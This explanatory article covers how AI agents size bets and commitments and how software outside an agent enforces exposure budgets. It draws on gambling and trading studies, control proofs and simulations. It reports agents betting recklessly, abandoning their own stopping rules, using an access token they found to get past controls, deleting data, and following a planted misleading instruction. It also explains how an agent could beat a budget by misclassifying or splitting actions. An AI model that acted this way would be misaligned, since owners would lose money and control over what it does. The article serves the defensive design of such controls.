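Some models bet more recklessly when they can change their stake. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10%. The Kelly stake was therefore zero, and the best choice was to stop at once. One version fixed every bet at $10, and the other let the model bet between $5 and $100.

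The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when their bets were fixed, and in 5% to 72% when they chose their own. After a single loss, the models that could choose increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58%. With a fixed bet, that share rose by only 10%, because there was less money left.

The wider range of stakes is only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues also compared models betting a fixed maximum every time with models betting any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over three models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model could choose the amount.

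They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with a maximum bet of $70. It went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it first chose, and in 85% when it could change its stake each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss. It may sometimes have had no choice, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 cannot bet $70 again.

The models also failed to keep to their own stopping rules. In a separate investment game, asking them to set a profit goal raised their bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they often increased the goal during play. All six models are several generations old, and some of the prompts withheld the odds, so the bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison is still a good reason to have an agent commit to a rule before the first bet and to check whether it changes the rule after a loss.

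### Live trading at the same leverage everywhere

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, from June to August 2026. It covers several hundred agents that people had set up to trade cryptocurrency contracts and similar products. Most traded with $10,000 in simulated money at live prices, and most ran on the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

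The agents borrowed to increase their bets. At five times leverage, an agent controls a $5,000 position with $1,000 of its own money. If the position falls by a little under 20%, the exchange closes it (liquidation), and the agent loses most or all of the $1,000.

Under the small-edge approximation, the Kelly stake is the edge (expected return) divided by variance, so it should fall sharply in more volatile markets. The researchers sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by recent volatility. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, so its variance was about 32 times as high. Its leverage should have been about 32 times lower if expected return were the same in both groups, or 5.7 times lower if expected return rose in proportion to volatility. But median leverage was 5x in every group, and the median position rose from $3,500 in the calmest group to $5,000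 in the most volatile.

Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Liquidated positions made up 3.2% of all positions but 74% of the total losses. Real accounts would probably have had more liquidations, because the simulation closed losing positions about twice as late as the exchange would.

In 45% of cases, the agents wrote down how far the price could move before liquidation, but they chose the same position size as agents that had not. Positions opened after such a statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think this is because agents mention the distance mostly when they are trading aggressively, so the higher rate is not evidence that the calculation itself does harm.

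In one sense the agents did follow a rule, because their leverage depended mainly on the owner's chosen risk setting and any leverage the owner specified in writing. But an owner's settings and written instructions could conflict. In an earlier system from the same company, the setting for how often to trade limited what written instructions could make an agent do, while in the newer system written instructions often overrode that setting. A principal therefore has to test which of two conflicting rules an agent will obey.

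A more capable model might not fix this. When Barton and colleagues gave 416 recorded situations to several frontier models, they found no statistically clear difference in the quality of the models' decisions. That comparison covered trading decisions in general, so some of the models may still size positions better than others.

### Comparing the implied stake with the actual one

A developer can check whether an agent follows its sizing rule by dividing the stake the agent placed on each action by the stake the rule implied. A result of 1 means the agent did what the rule required. For Claude's three bets on Burnley's match, the results are 0.98, 1.02 and 1.23. The last is higher, probably because the software had a minimum bet.

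| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Close to 1, but the reserve keeps shrinking | The forecasts are too optimistic |
| Changes from bet to bet for no clear reason | The agent wrote a rule but does not use it |
| Rises as the reserve falls | The rule uses an out-of-date reserve |
| Rises after losses | The agent is chasing its losses |
| One value far above the rest | The agent overrode the rule or sent a faulty command |

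Before it acts, the agent should log its forecast, the expected gain and loss, the reserve and the rule in force. Otherwise it could choose its stake first and then report a probability that justifies it. The record of the actual stake should come from the bookmaker, bank or cloud provider, because the agent may be wrong about how much it staked. Bets that are open at the same time should also be checked together, since 13 modest stakes can add up to 38% of the reserve.

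When the rule implies a stake of zero, the ratio is undefined, so the developer should count any action the agent takes as a breach. An all-or-nothing action that fails the logarithmic test should also count as a breach, even if it works.

A weekly review of the log would have found Kimi's 98% bet only after the money had gone. To prevent such a bet, software has to make the comparison before it sends the order.

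## Enforcing a total limit outside the agent

Checking each action separately can stop one reckless bet, such as Kimi's 98% stake, but not a series of modest ones that add up to too much. An exposure budget is a limit on total residual loss that software outside the agent enforces. Before each action, the software adds the possible loss to the running total and blocks the action if the new total would exceed the limit.

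The limit has to block actions, because a warning can arrive too late. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent kept trying to fix a corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000 before anyone noticed. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) points out that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail.

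That kind of hard limit covers only the cost of running the model. An agent can delete a database while spending only a few cents, so a limit on irreversible loss requires assigning a loss value to each action.

### Pricing each action before it runs

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) describes software that prices an agent's actions as an insurer prices risks. The agent holds no passwords or access tokens and can only propose actions. The software sorts each proposal into one of seven classes, using the tool's technical specification rather than the agent's description of the action. Each class has a fixed safe default.

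| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Count the rows in a table | Run it as proposed |
| Adding | Save an internal note | Run it as proposed |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Run it as proposed |
| Reversible change | Update a row | Record what would change |
| Destruction | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a large refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
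| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Pause and pass it to a person |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the budget. A fixed cap separates small payments from large ones, and it does not rise when the agent has more budget left. A payment that also commits the principal to a third party counts as an outside commitment, because the principal can't cancel that obligation alone.

An action in one of the other four classes goes through three steps.

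1. **Quote.** The software estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default and adds a safety margin. The result is the price.
2. **Bind.** If the price fits the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a permit for that exact action. If not, it carries out the safe default or passes the decision to a person.
3. **Commit.** Just before the action runs, the software checks that the relevant data have not changed since the quote. If they have, it calculates a new price or uses the safe default.

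Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the agent proposes three changes that would use 400, 500 and 300 of it. The first two go ahead, leaving 100, so the software records the third without making it. The software doesn't restore any of the budget when an action turns out to be harmless, so the budget can run out well before actual losses reach 1,000.

An agent could also get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large one into small ones. Chen's remedy is to base the price on the running total. If E is the total paid to one customer so far and Φ(E) is the price of that total, then the price of the next payment is

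Φ(E after) − Φ(E before)

When these differences are added up, only the first and last totals remain, so splitting a payment does not change how much of the budget it uses. In Chen's example, Φ(E) is 1.5 times the amount above $50, so a $500 refund and ten $50 coupons both use 675. With a budget of 500, though, software that checked the coupons one at a time would release seven before refusing the eighth. Chen therefore has the software check the whole set before releasing any. This works only if the software identifies the payments as belonging together.

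### How the interface performed

Chen tested the interface by simulating five customer-service requests, and counted wrongly refusing a customer as a loss. Without controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each payment allowed 75% of the agent's consequential actions, weighted by importance, but the average loss was still $287. A budget of 700 allowed 77% and reduced the average loss to $147.

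In the database tests, deleting a table had a price of about 6,400. No agent deleted one with a budget of 6,250, but with 6,500, agents did so in 53% of 360 replayed runs. The average loss was then $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 without controls. A budget larger than the price of the worst action permits that action at least once. If the principal never wants it to happen, the software has to forbid it.

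In a smaller live test, a budget of 500 prevented every loss in 30 runs with three models. This was almost guaranteed, because the harmful actions were priced far above 500. After the first refusal, the models proposed between 1 and 2.4 more priced actions on average.

The interface has no effect on actions that bypass it. The PocketOS agent had found its own access token, so a budget would not have stopped it unless Railway had accepted commands only from the budgeting software.

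### What the budget guarantees

A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proves that the total stays within the budget if every price is high enough. Let cᵢ be the true cost of action i, measured as the risk it adds compared with its safe default. Let Pᵢ be its price and B the starting budget. The software never spends more than it has, so the prices add up to at most B. If each price is at least the true cost, then

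c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ B

The theorem allows for uncertainty about the prices. If there is a 95% chance that all of them are high enough, there is at least a 95% chance that the total true cost stays within B.

The proof is simple because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. The true cost in the theorem is a measure of risk, so to limit actual losses, the developer must set prices that those losses rarely exceed. Suppose an agent will take 100 actions and the developer accepts a 5% chance that any of them loses more than its price. If the developer divides that 5% equally among the actions, each price must cover the loss 99.95% of the time. To confirm this with 95% confidence from past results alone, the developer would need about 6,000 actions that all lost less than their price. Even that record might not apply, because an agent may choose different actions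 once the software charges for them.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee better results overall. Chen points out that an agent facing high prices may switch to actions that do harm elsewhere, or may find no cheaper alternative and do nothing.

### Many agents sharing one limit

A principal with many agents needs one budget for all of them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes software that counts every action against the budgets of the agent, the group of agents working on the same job, and the whole company. The action runs only if all three budgets have enough left for it.

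The software reserves the charge before the action starts, so two agents cannot spend the same money at once. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar system for computing resources. Before each operation, the system reserves the most that operation could use. Afterwards it records the actual use, or counts the full reservation if it cannot tell how much was used. A failure in recording cannot undo an action already taken outside the system, so the limit depends on the reservation.

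Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company that tolerates $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. After recovery, the company lost an average of 25% of an order's value. Each order used up budget equal to 52% of its value, enough to cover the loss on 95% of orders. A market alert briefly made every agent 100 times as likely to buy.

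With checks only on single orders, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average, even though every order was within the rules. A fleet of 10 agents stayed within the limit, but a fleet of 200 reached 9.7 times the limit and a fleet of 1,000 reached 48 times.

The shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run. Losses were about 48% of the limit regardless of fleet size, because a company that charges 52% of each order against the budget and loses 25% on average will use up the budget when its losses reach about 25/52 of the limit. The remaining margin protects against orders that lose more than average.

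Charging the budget for residual loss also let the fleet do more work than limiting the total price of all orders. It completed 1.8 times as much business by value when some orders were refundable and others final, but this fell to 1.2 times as the orders became more alike.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several errors.

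| Charges | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | Within the limit in all 300 runs |
| Half the correct level | Over the limit in 32% of runs |
| Four times the correct level | Only 5% of proposed purchases completed, by value |
| Correct until a shared shock cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | Over the limit in 59% of runs |

At half the correct level, the software charges 26% of an order's value against the budget, barely more than the average loss. When the budget is fully spent, the average loss is therefore about 96% of the limit, and ordinary variation is enough to push many runs over it.

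The shared shock raises the average loss to 75% of an order's value while the charge stays at 52%. If agents spent the whole budget during the shock, the company would lose about $360,000 on average, and the software would still show it as within its $250,000 limit. Raising the charge after the shock is detected helps only if this is done almost immediately. In a shock lasting 50 time steps, 39% of runs still went over the limit with a delay of five steps, and the correction made no difference with a delay of ten.

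Charging an action too little against the limit resembles overbetting, because the agents take on more risk than the principal chose. Overcharging resembles underbetting, which slows growth on the Kelly curve but never makes it negative. Overcharging is also easier to notice, because people complain when their orders don't go through, whereas undercharging looks like success until the losses arrive. A developer who is unsure how much to charge should therefore err toward overcharging, unless refusing the work would itself do serious harm, as it would when restoring a service that customers depend on.

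An agent can also defeat the limit by deliberately misreporting its actions. If it makes an irreversible action look reversible, the software will count too little against the limit. The agent should therefore have no say in how the software classifies its actions, and when the software cannot identify an action, it should count the largest amount that might apply.

### Agents that make the same mistake

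Adding up separate charges works best when agents make independent mistakes, because unusually large losses then tend to be offset by small ones elsewhere. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for N agents whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. Suppose fifty agents each have losses with a standard deviation of $5,000. The standard deviation of the total loss is about $35,000 if the losses are independent and about $220,000 if they have a correlation of 0.77.

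*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These are old models, and losses from purchases need not be as closely correlated as errors in forecasts. But newer models may be no more independent. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, the more capable ones had more strongly correlated errors, though seven models are too few to establish a general trend.

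Using models from several companies helps less than it might seem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the correlation between different models implied about 2.2 for a mixed group of ten. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a group's diversity.

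Agreement between agents is useful when they are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every model received the same false commentary, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as before.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found the same kind of dependence in public records of agent tests. A misleading instruction in a shared resource led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. They suggest raising the charge for each further action that responds to the same event, but regard setting these charges as the main unsolved problem. Until there is a better method, a developer can treat all agents acting on the same information as one agent and charge for the loss that would result if they were all wrong.

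### Why stopping after a loss is too late

A circuit breaker, which halts every agent once losses reach a limit, is simpler than an exposure budget because nobody has to price actions in advance. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a breaker that detected losses instantly held them to 1.03 times the limit. When losses took 50 time steps to appear, it held them to 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than the 2.4 times reached without a breaker.

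The instant breaker did well because the losses came in many small pieces. It would not have helped against a single loss larger than the limit. In practice, losses are also often discovered late. For example, a company may not find out that a purchase was a mistake until the supplier refuses a refund.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the argument mathematically. If an irreversible disaster happens at an average rate of h per month, the chance of at least one in T months is

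1 − e^(−hT)

A 1% monthly risk compounds to 21% over two years. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention can reduce the risk, for example by removing the agent's ability to take the action.

This conclusion follows from assuming that the action is complete the moment it starts and that nothing done while the agent is running changes how often it happens. The second assumption is too strong for many agents. A monitor that detects strange behavior may shut the agent down before it deletes anything. A halt can also prevent a second disaster if the principal survives the first. The argument is strongest for an action that comes without warning and could ruin the principal on its own.

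Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that monitoring can work if there is a delay between starting an action and its becoming final. They count a mandatory delay as prevention, because someone has to build it in beforehand. The 48-hour delay Railway added for deletions is an example. Trading firms likewise block oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because an executed trade is final.

### Setting and refilling the budget

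The principal should set the budget, since it depends on how much the principal can afford to lose. Neither the agent nor the team waiting for its work should be able to raise the budget. A firm with a $50,000 reserve might decide that it can lose 20% in a month, which gives a monthly budget of $10,000. Some losses, such as leaked customer records, are hard to express in money and may need a separate budget.

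A budget larger than the loss a principal can tolerate is risky, even though actual losses are usually well below the charges. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget of twice the tolerated loss led to excessive losses in up to 33% of runs. A budget equal to the tolerated loss allowed all the routine purchases before the alert and 14% of those in the rush that followed. Half that budget still allowed 93% of the routine purchases.

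The refill period determines which losses the budget can stop. A daily budget of $250,000 limits a sudden rush of charges but permits $5 million over 20 trading days. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a harmful series of transactions spread over three periods, the refills let 72% of it through. Adding a fixed limit for the whole duration either stopped work or made no difference. The principal therefore needs to choose the longer limit as carefully as the daily one.

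The refill should also depend on what is left of the reserve, as a Kelly bettor's stake depends on the remaining bankroll. If the firm with $50,000 loses $20,000, a budget of 20% should fall from $10,000 to $6,000 the next month. A fixed refill would let the agent risk a larger share of the reserve after each loss.

Some actions will be worth taking after the budget has run out, so the principal needs a way to approve exceptions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give each exception its own recorded allowance instead of raising the budget, and they limit how many a person can approve. In their simulation, allowing 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure. They did not count losses from these exceptions as breaking the limit, but the company still has to pay for them. A principal that cannot afford to lose more than $250,000 should set the ordinary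 budget lower and keep the difference for exceptions.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats people's attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk. This matters most just after a rush, when many agents request exceptions at once and reviewers have the least time for each.

If the limit allows no exceptions, useful work stops when the budget runs out and can't resume until the next refill, even if that work is routine and unrelated to what used up the budget. Separate budgets for different jobs reduce this problem. When one group of agents in the simulation was overspending, capping it at 60% of the total budget raised the share of work that another group completed from 48% to 89%.

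A budget can also run out halfway through a job that is unsafe to abandon, such as moving a database. Before the agent starts, the software should reserve enough of the budget to finish the whole job and to undo it.

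## One commitment sized by every rule

The rules in the earlier sections can lead to very different commitment sizes for the same decision. In this invented case, an agent manages a reserve of $100,000 and may put any part of it into a non-refundable contract, which will either double the amount committed or lose it. Of 25 similar contracts, 15 succeeded.

### What each rule recommends

The success rate so far is 60%, so the estimated edge is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. An agent that maximises expected gain stakes the whole $100,000 reserve, while one that applies full Kelly to the raw 60% stakes 20% of it, or $20,000.

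The estimated success rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/25) = 0.098, and the edge has twice that, 0.196. The shrinkage formula gives a fraction of 0.20²/(0.20² + 0.196²) = 0.51 and a stake of about $10,200. The version that adjusts for the edge being an estimate gives a fraction of 1 − 0.196²/0.20² = 0.04 and a stake of $800. The results differ this much because the estimated edge is barely larger than its standard error, which makes it too uncertain to determine how far to shrink.

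A Bayesian agent stakes the full Kelly fraction, calculated from its posterior mean success rate. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, derive the stake for a bettor who initially treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After w successes in L attempts, the stake is (2w − L)/(L + 2) of the reserve. With 15 successes in 25 attempts, that is 5/27, or about $18,500. A sceptical agent might instead start with a prior centred on 50% that carries the weight of 100 earlier contracts, known as Beta(50, 50). Its posterior mean is (15 + 50)/(25 + 100) = 52%, and its stake is $4,000.

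If the principal will accept a 1% chance of the reserve ever halving, the drawdown formula again limits the stake to 26% of Kelly, or about $5,200. Busseti and colleagues' equation for two-outcome bets gives almost the same stake, $5,300. Both figures assume that the agent will keep staking the same share on contracts like this one. If it will sign only one, any stake below $50,000 satisfies the limit, because a single loss could not halve the reserve.

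A cautious agent might use the lowest plausible success rate. The 90% lower bound is 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.098, or about 47%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 45%. At either rate the contract is a losing bet, so the agent stakes nothing and asks a person. If the 60% success rate came from 100 contracts, the bound would be about 54%, and the agent would stake about $7,400.

Under a proportional impact penalty, the agent stakes the full $100,000 if the penalty's weight λ is below the edge of 0.20, and nothing if λ is above it. A small change in the estimated edge can therefore switch the stake just as a small change in λ can. With λ at 0.19, replacing the raw edge of 0.20 with the uniform prior's 0.185 reduces the stake from $100,000 to zero.

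A quantilizer needs a distribution of what people ordinarily do. Suppose they put between $1,000 and $10,000 into such contracts, with every amount equally likely, and the agent picks at random from the best tenth of these amounts, ranked by expected gain at 60%. The best tenth runs from $9,100 to $10,000.

An exposure budget of $5,000 caps the commitment at $5,000. Chen's method compares an action with a safe default, and not signing would lose nothing, so the whole sum counts against the budget. The agent still needs another rule to choose an amount below the cap.

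| Rule | Stake | What it needs to know | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $100,000 | Whether the edge is positive | A single failure |
| Full Kelly on the raw rate | $20,000 | The true success rate | An overestimate |
| Full Kelly, uniform prior | $18,500 | The record | A lucky short record |
| Shrinkage for sampling error | $10,200 | The edge and its standard error | An edge no larger than its error |
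| Quantilizer | $9,100 to $10,000 | What people ordinarily stake | People who are sometimes reckless |
| 1% chance of ever halving | $5,200 | The true odds and the principal's tolerance | An overestimate |
| Exposure budget | At most $5,000 | The most the contract could lose | A loss estimate that is too low |
| Full Kelly, sceptical prior | $4,000 | How similar contracts usually turn out | A prior based on the wrong contracts |
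| Lowest plausible rate | Nothing, and ask | The range of plausible rates | A range wide enough to rule out everything |
| Proportional impact penalty | $100,000 or nothing | The right penalty weight | A slightly wrong weight |

### How much 25 results can support

If contracts succeeded only half the time, 25 of them would still produce 15 or more successes about 21% of the time, so the record could easily be luck. The chance that the true rate is 50% or lower is 16% under the uniform prior and 33% under the sceptical prior.

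The uniform prior leads to very large stakes after a good run, even though it sounds neutral. If all 25 contracts had succeeded, the agent would put in about $92,600, compared with $20,000 under the sceptical prior.

Medo and colleagues also give a formula for average growth over all the records a bettor might have seen. If the true rate is 60% and the agent has 25 results, the uniform prior produces growth of about 0.65% per contract, a third of what the agent would get if it knew the odds. The same calculation for the sceptical prior gives about 0.72%. The sceptical agent does slightly better, even though the true rate is well above what it expected, because it avoids huge stakes after lucky records. When the true rate is 52%, Medo and colleagues find that an agent with the uniform prior needs at least 438 results before it makes money on average.

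All these figures assume that the agent did not choose this type of contract for its good record. Li derives a limit on how many candidates an agent can choose among before the correction for selection cancels the whole edge. Ignoring costs and any fading of the edge, the limit is exp(nμ²/2), where n is the number of results and μ is the edge divided by the standard deviation of a single result. Here the limit is about 1.7, so if the agent picked the better of just two types of contract, Li's correction would reduce its stake to zero. The correction is deliberately large. The average overestimate for the better of two worthless options is 0.56 standard errors, or 11 points of edge, and subtracting that would leave an edge of nine points.

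The agent can apply both the sceptical prior and the drawdown limit, because the prior corrects the estimate and the limit reflects the principal's tolerance for loss. Together they give a stake of 26% of $4,000, or about $1,050. The agent should not also apply the 51% shrinkage fraction, because the prior already corrects for the same sampling error. At that stake, the $5,000 budget would have no effect unless the agent made a mistake or signed several contracts.

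### What happens if the success rate is lower

The table shows the typical reserve after 20 such contracts if the agent stakes the same share of its reserve each time. The typical number of successes is 12 at a 60% success rate, 10 at 50% and 9 at 45%.

| First stake | True rate 60% | True rate 50% | True rate 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $150,000 | $66,000 | $44,000 |
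| $18,500 | $149,000 | $71,000 | $48,000 |
| $10,200 | $136,000 | $90,000 | $73,000 |
| $9,550 (the quantilizer's average) | $134,000 | $91,000 | $75,000 |
| $5,200 | $120,000 | $97,000 | $88,000 |
| $5,000 | $119,000 | $98,000 | $88,000 |
| $4,000 | $115,000 | $98,000 | $91,000 |
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Staking $20,000 instead of $4,000 adds about $34,000 if the true success rate is 60%, but costs about $32,000 if it is 50% and $46,000 if it is 45%. To maximize logarithmic growth, the $20,000 stake is better than the $4,000 stake only if the agent's success estimate, after all corrections, is above 56%. A $10,200 stake is better than $4,000 if the estimate is above 53.6%.

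If the true rate is 52%, as the sceptical prior suggests, the $5,200 stake set by the drawdown limit is more than the full Kelly amount, and the chance of the reserve ever halving is about 69% instead of 1%.

The total at risk can grow quickly if the agent receives several offers at once. For five independent contracts, each with a 60% chance of success, Medo and colleagues' equation gives a Kelly stake of about $16,500 per contract, or about $83,000 in all. If all five depend on the same fact, such as whether one customer will pay, they amount to a single bet and the total should be $20,000. The budget limits the total to $5,000 in both cases, so it protects an agent that has mistaken one bet for five.

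### A comparison on real bets

Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, compared several of these rules on 2,700 horse races, 16,000 basketball games and 32,000 football matches. They tuned each adjustable rule on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time shuffling the games and leaving out a random tenth. They counted a run as ruined if the money ever fell below 0.01% of its starting level.

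The table gives the median final wealth as a multiple of the starting amount, with the share of ruined runs in brackets.

| Rule | Horse racing | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 4.11 (0.6%) | Almost nothing (100%) | Almost nothing (100%) |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 (0%) | 2.40 (0%) | 10.05 (0%) |
| Kelly with a drawdown limit | 3.30 (0%) | 2.21 (0%) | 10.25 (0%) |
| Robust Kelly | 2.97 (0%) | 1.39 (0%) | 6.20 (0%) |

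Full Kelly had the highest median in horse racing, the only sport where the forecasts were more accurate than the odds. In the other two sports, every full Kelly run ended in ruin, while the three cautious rules made money from the same forecasts. Robust Kelly grew most slowly but had the smallest losses. Its lowest point in any football run was 28% of the starting money, compared with 9% for the drawdown limit and 3% for fractional Kelly.

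The cautious rules could profit from forecasts worse than the bookmaker's because a bettor can be right about which side to back but wrong about how much to stake. Uhrín and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, where the bettor estimates 55% and the bookmaker 65%. Tails pays $2.71 for each dollar staked, so it is worth backing. But the bettor's estimate gives a Kelly stake of about 13% of the bankroll, when the correct stake is 5%. Full Kelly would shrink the bankroll over time, while half Kelly would grow it.

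This is good evidence for scaling down stakes, but the researchers could use thousands of past games to choose how far, and an agent with 25 contracts has much less data. The 1,000 runs also reused the same games, so they are weak evidence of how the rules would perform in other seasons.

Another approach is to lower the estimates and then apply the Kelly rule. Thorp describes a 1994 test of a sports betting system that used Kelly staking with deliberately low estimates of the edge. Over 101 days, a $50,000 bankroll earned $123,000, while the predicted profit was about $89,000. Thorp attributes the difference partly to the low estimates and partly to luck.

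### A contract of one fixed size

Now suppose the seller offers the contract only at $100,000. If it fails, the company closes. The record is still 15 successes in 25.

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Expected gain | Sign |
| Logarithmic growth, with either prior or the raw rate | Refuse |
| A fraction of Kelly | None, because the agent cannot sign part of the contract |
| 1% limit on the chance of ruin | Refuse |
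| Lowest plausible rate | Refuse and ask |
| Proportional impact penalty | Sign if λ is below 0.20 |
| Quantilizer | Refuse if people never take such a risk |
| $5,000 exposure budget | Refuse |

The quantilizer's result depends on how often people would take a rare action. If one person in 1,000 would sign, an agent that picks from the best tenth by expected gain would sign one time in 100. An overconfident agent cannot use its forecast to justify exceeding the budget, because the budget limit does not depend on the forecast.

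The logarithmic test can also show how large a reserve the contract would require. Foster and Hart (2013), in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*, define the required reserve R as the one at which accepting a gamble leaves expected logarithmic growth at zero:

average of ln(1 + gain/R) = 0

A loss counts as a negative gain. The $100,000 contract requires a reserve of about $257,000 at a 60% success rate, and about $1.25 million at the sceptical estimate of 52%. Foster and Hart show that someone who knows the odds and takes only gambles for which their reserve is large enough will never go bankrupt, whatever sequence of gambles they face.

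The required reserve is a bare minimum because it allows no growth. Foster and Hart prove that any other measure satisfying their four conditions requires a larger reserve and corresponds to a more risk-averse person. Someone twice as risk-averse as a logarithmic bettor would need $500,000 at the 60% rate.

A company with only $100,000 could look for partners to share the contract. Under the logarithmic test, it could take up to about $39,000 of the contract at a 60% success rate, but only about $8,000 at 52%. Once the company can choose its share, the sizing rules apply again and give amounts much smaller than these maximums.

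If the contract succeeded 99.5% of the time, the logarithmic test would still rule it out, while a 1% limit on the chance of ruin would allow it once. But 25 contracts are far too few to show that the risk is that low. Even if all 25 succeeded, a failure rate as high as 11% would still be plausible at 95% confidence.

The choice is harder if refusing could also end the company. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of closing without the contract and is sure to survive if the contract succeeds. The logarithmic test cannot rank the two options, the 1% limit rejects both, and the budget blocks the contract whatever the risk of refusing. The agent can still compare the chances of survival. Signing is better at the raw estimate of 60% and the sceptical estimate of 52%, but worse at the lower bound of 47%. The agent should give its principal all three figures and ask whether the company can find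 new money or a smaller contract before the offer expires.
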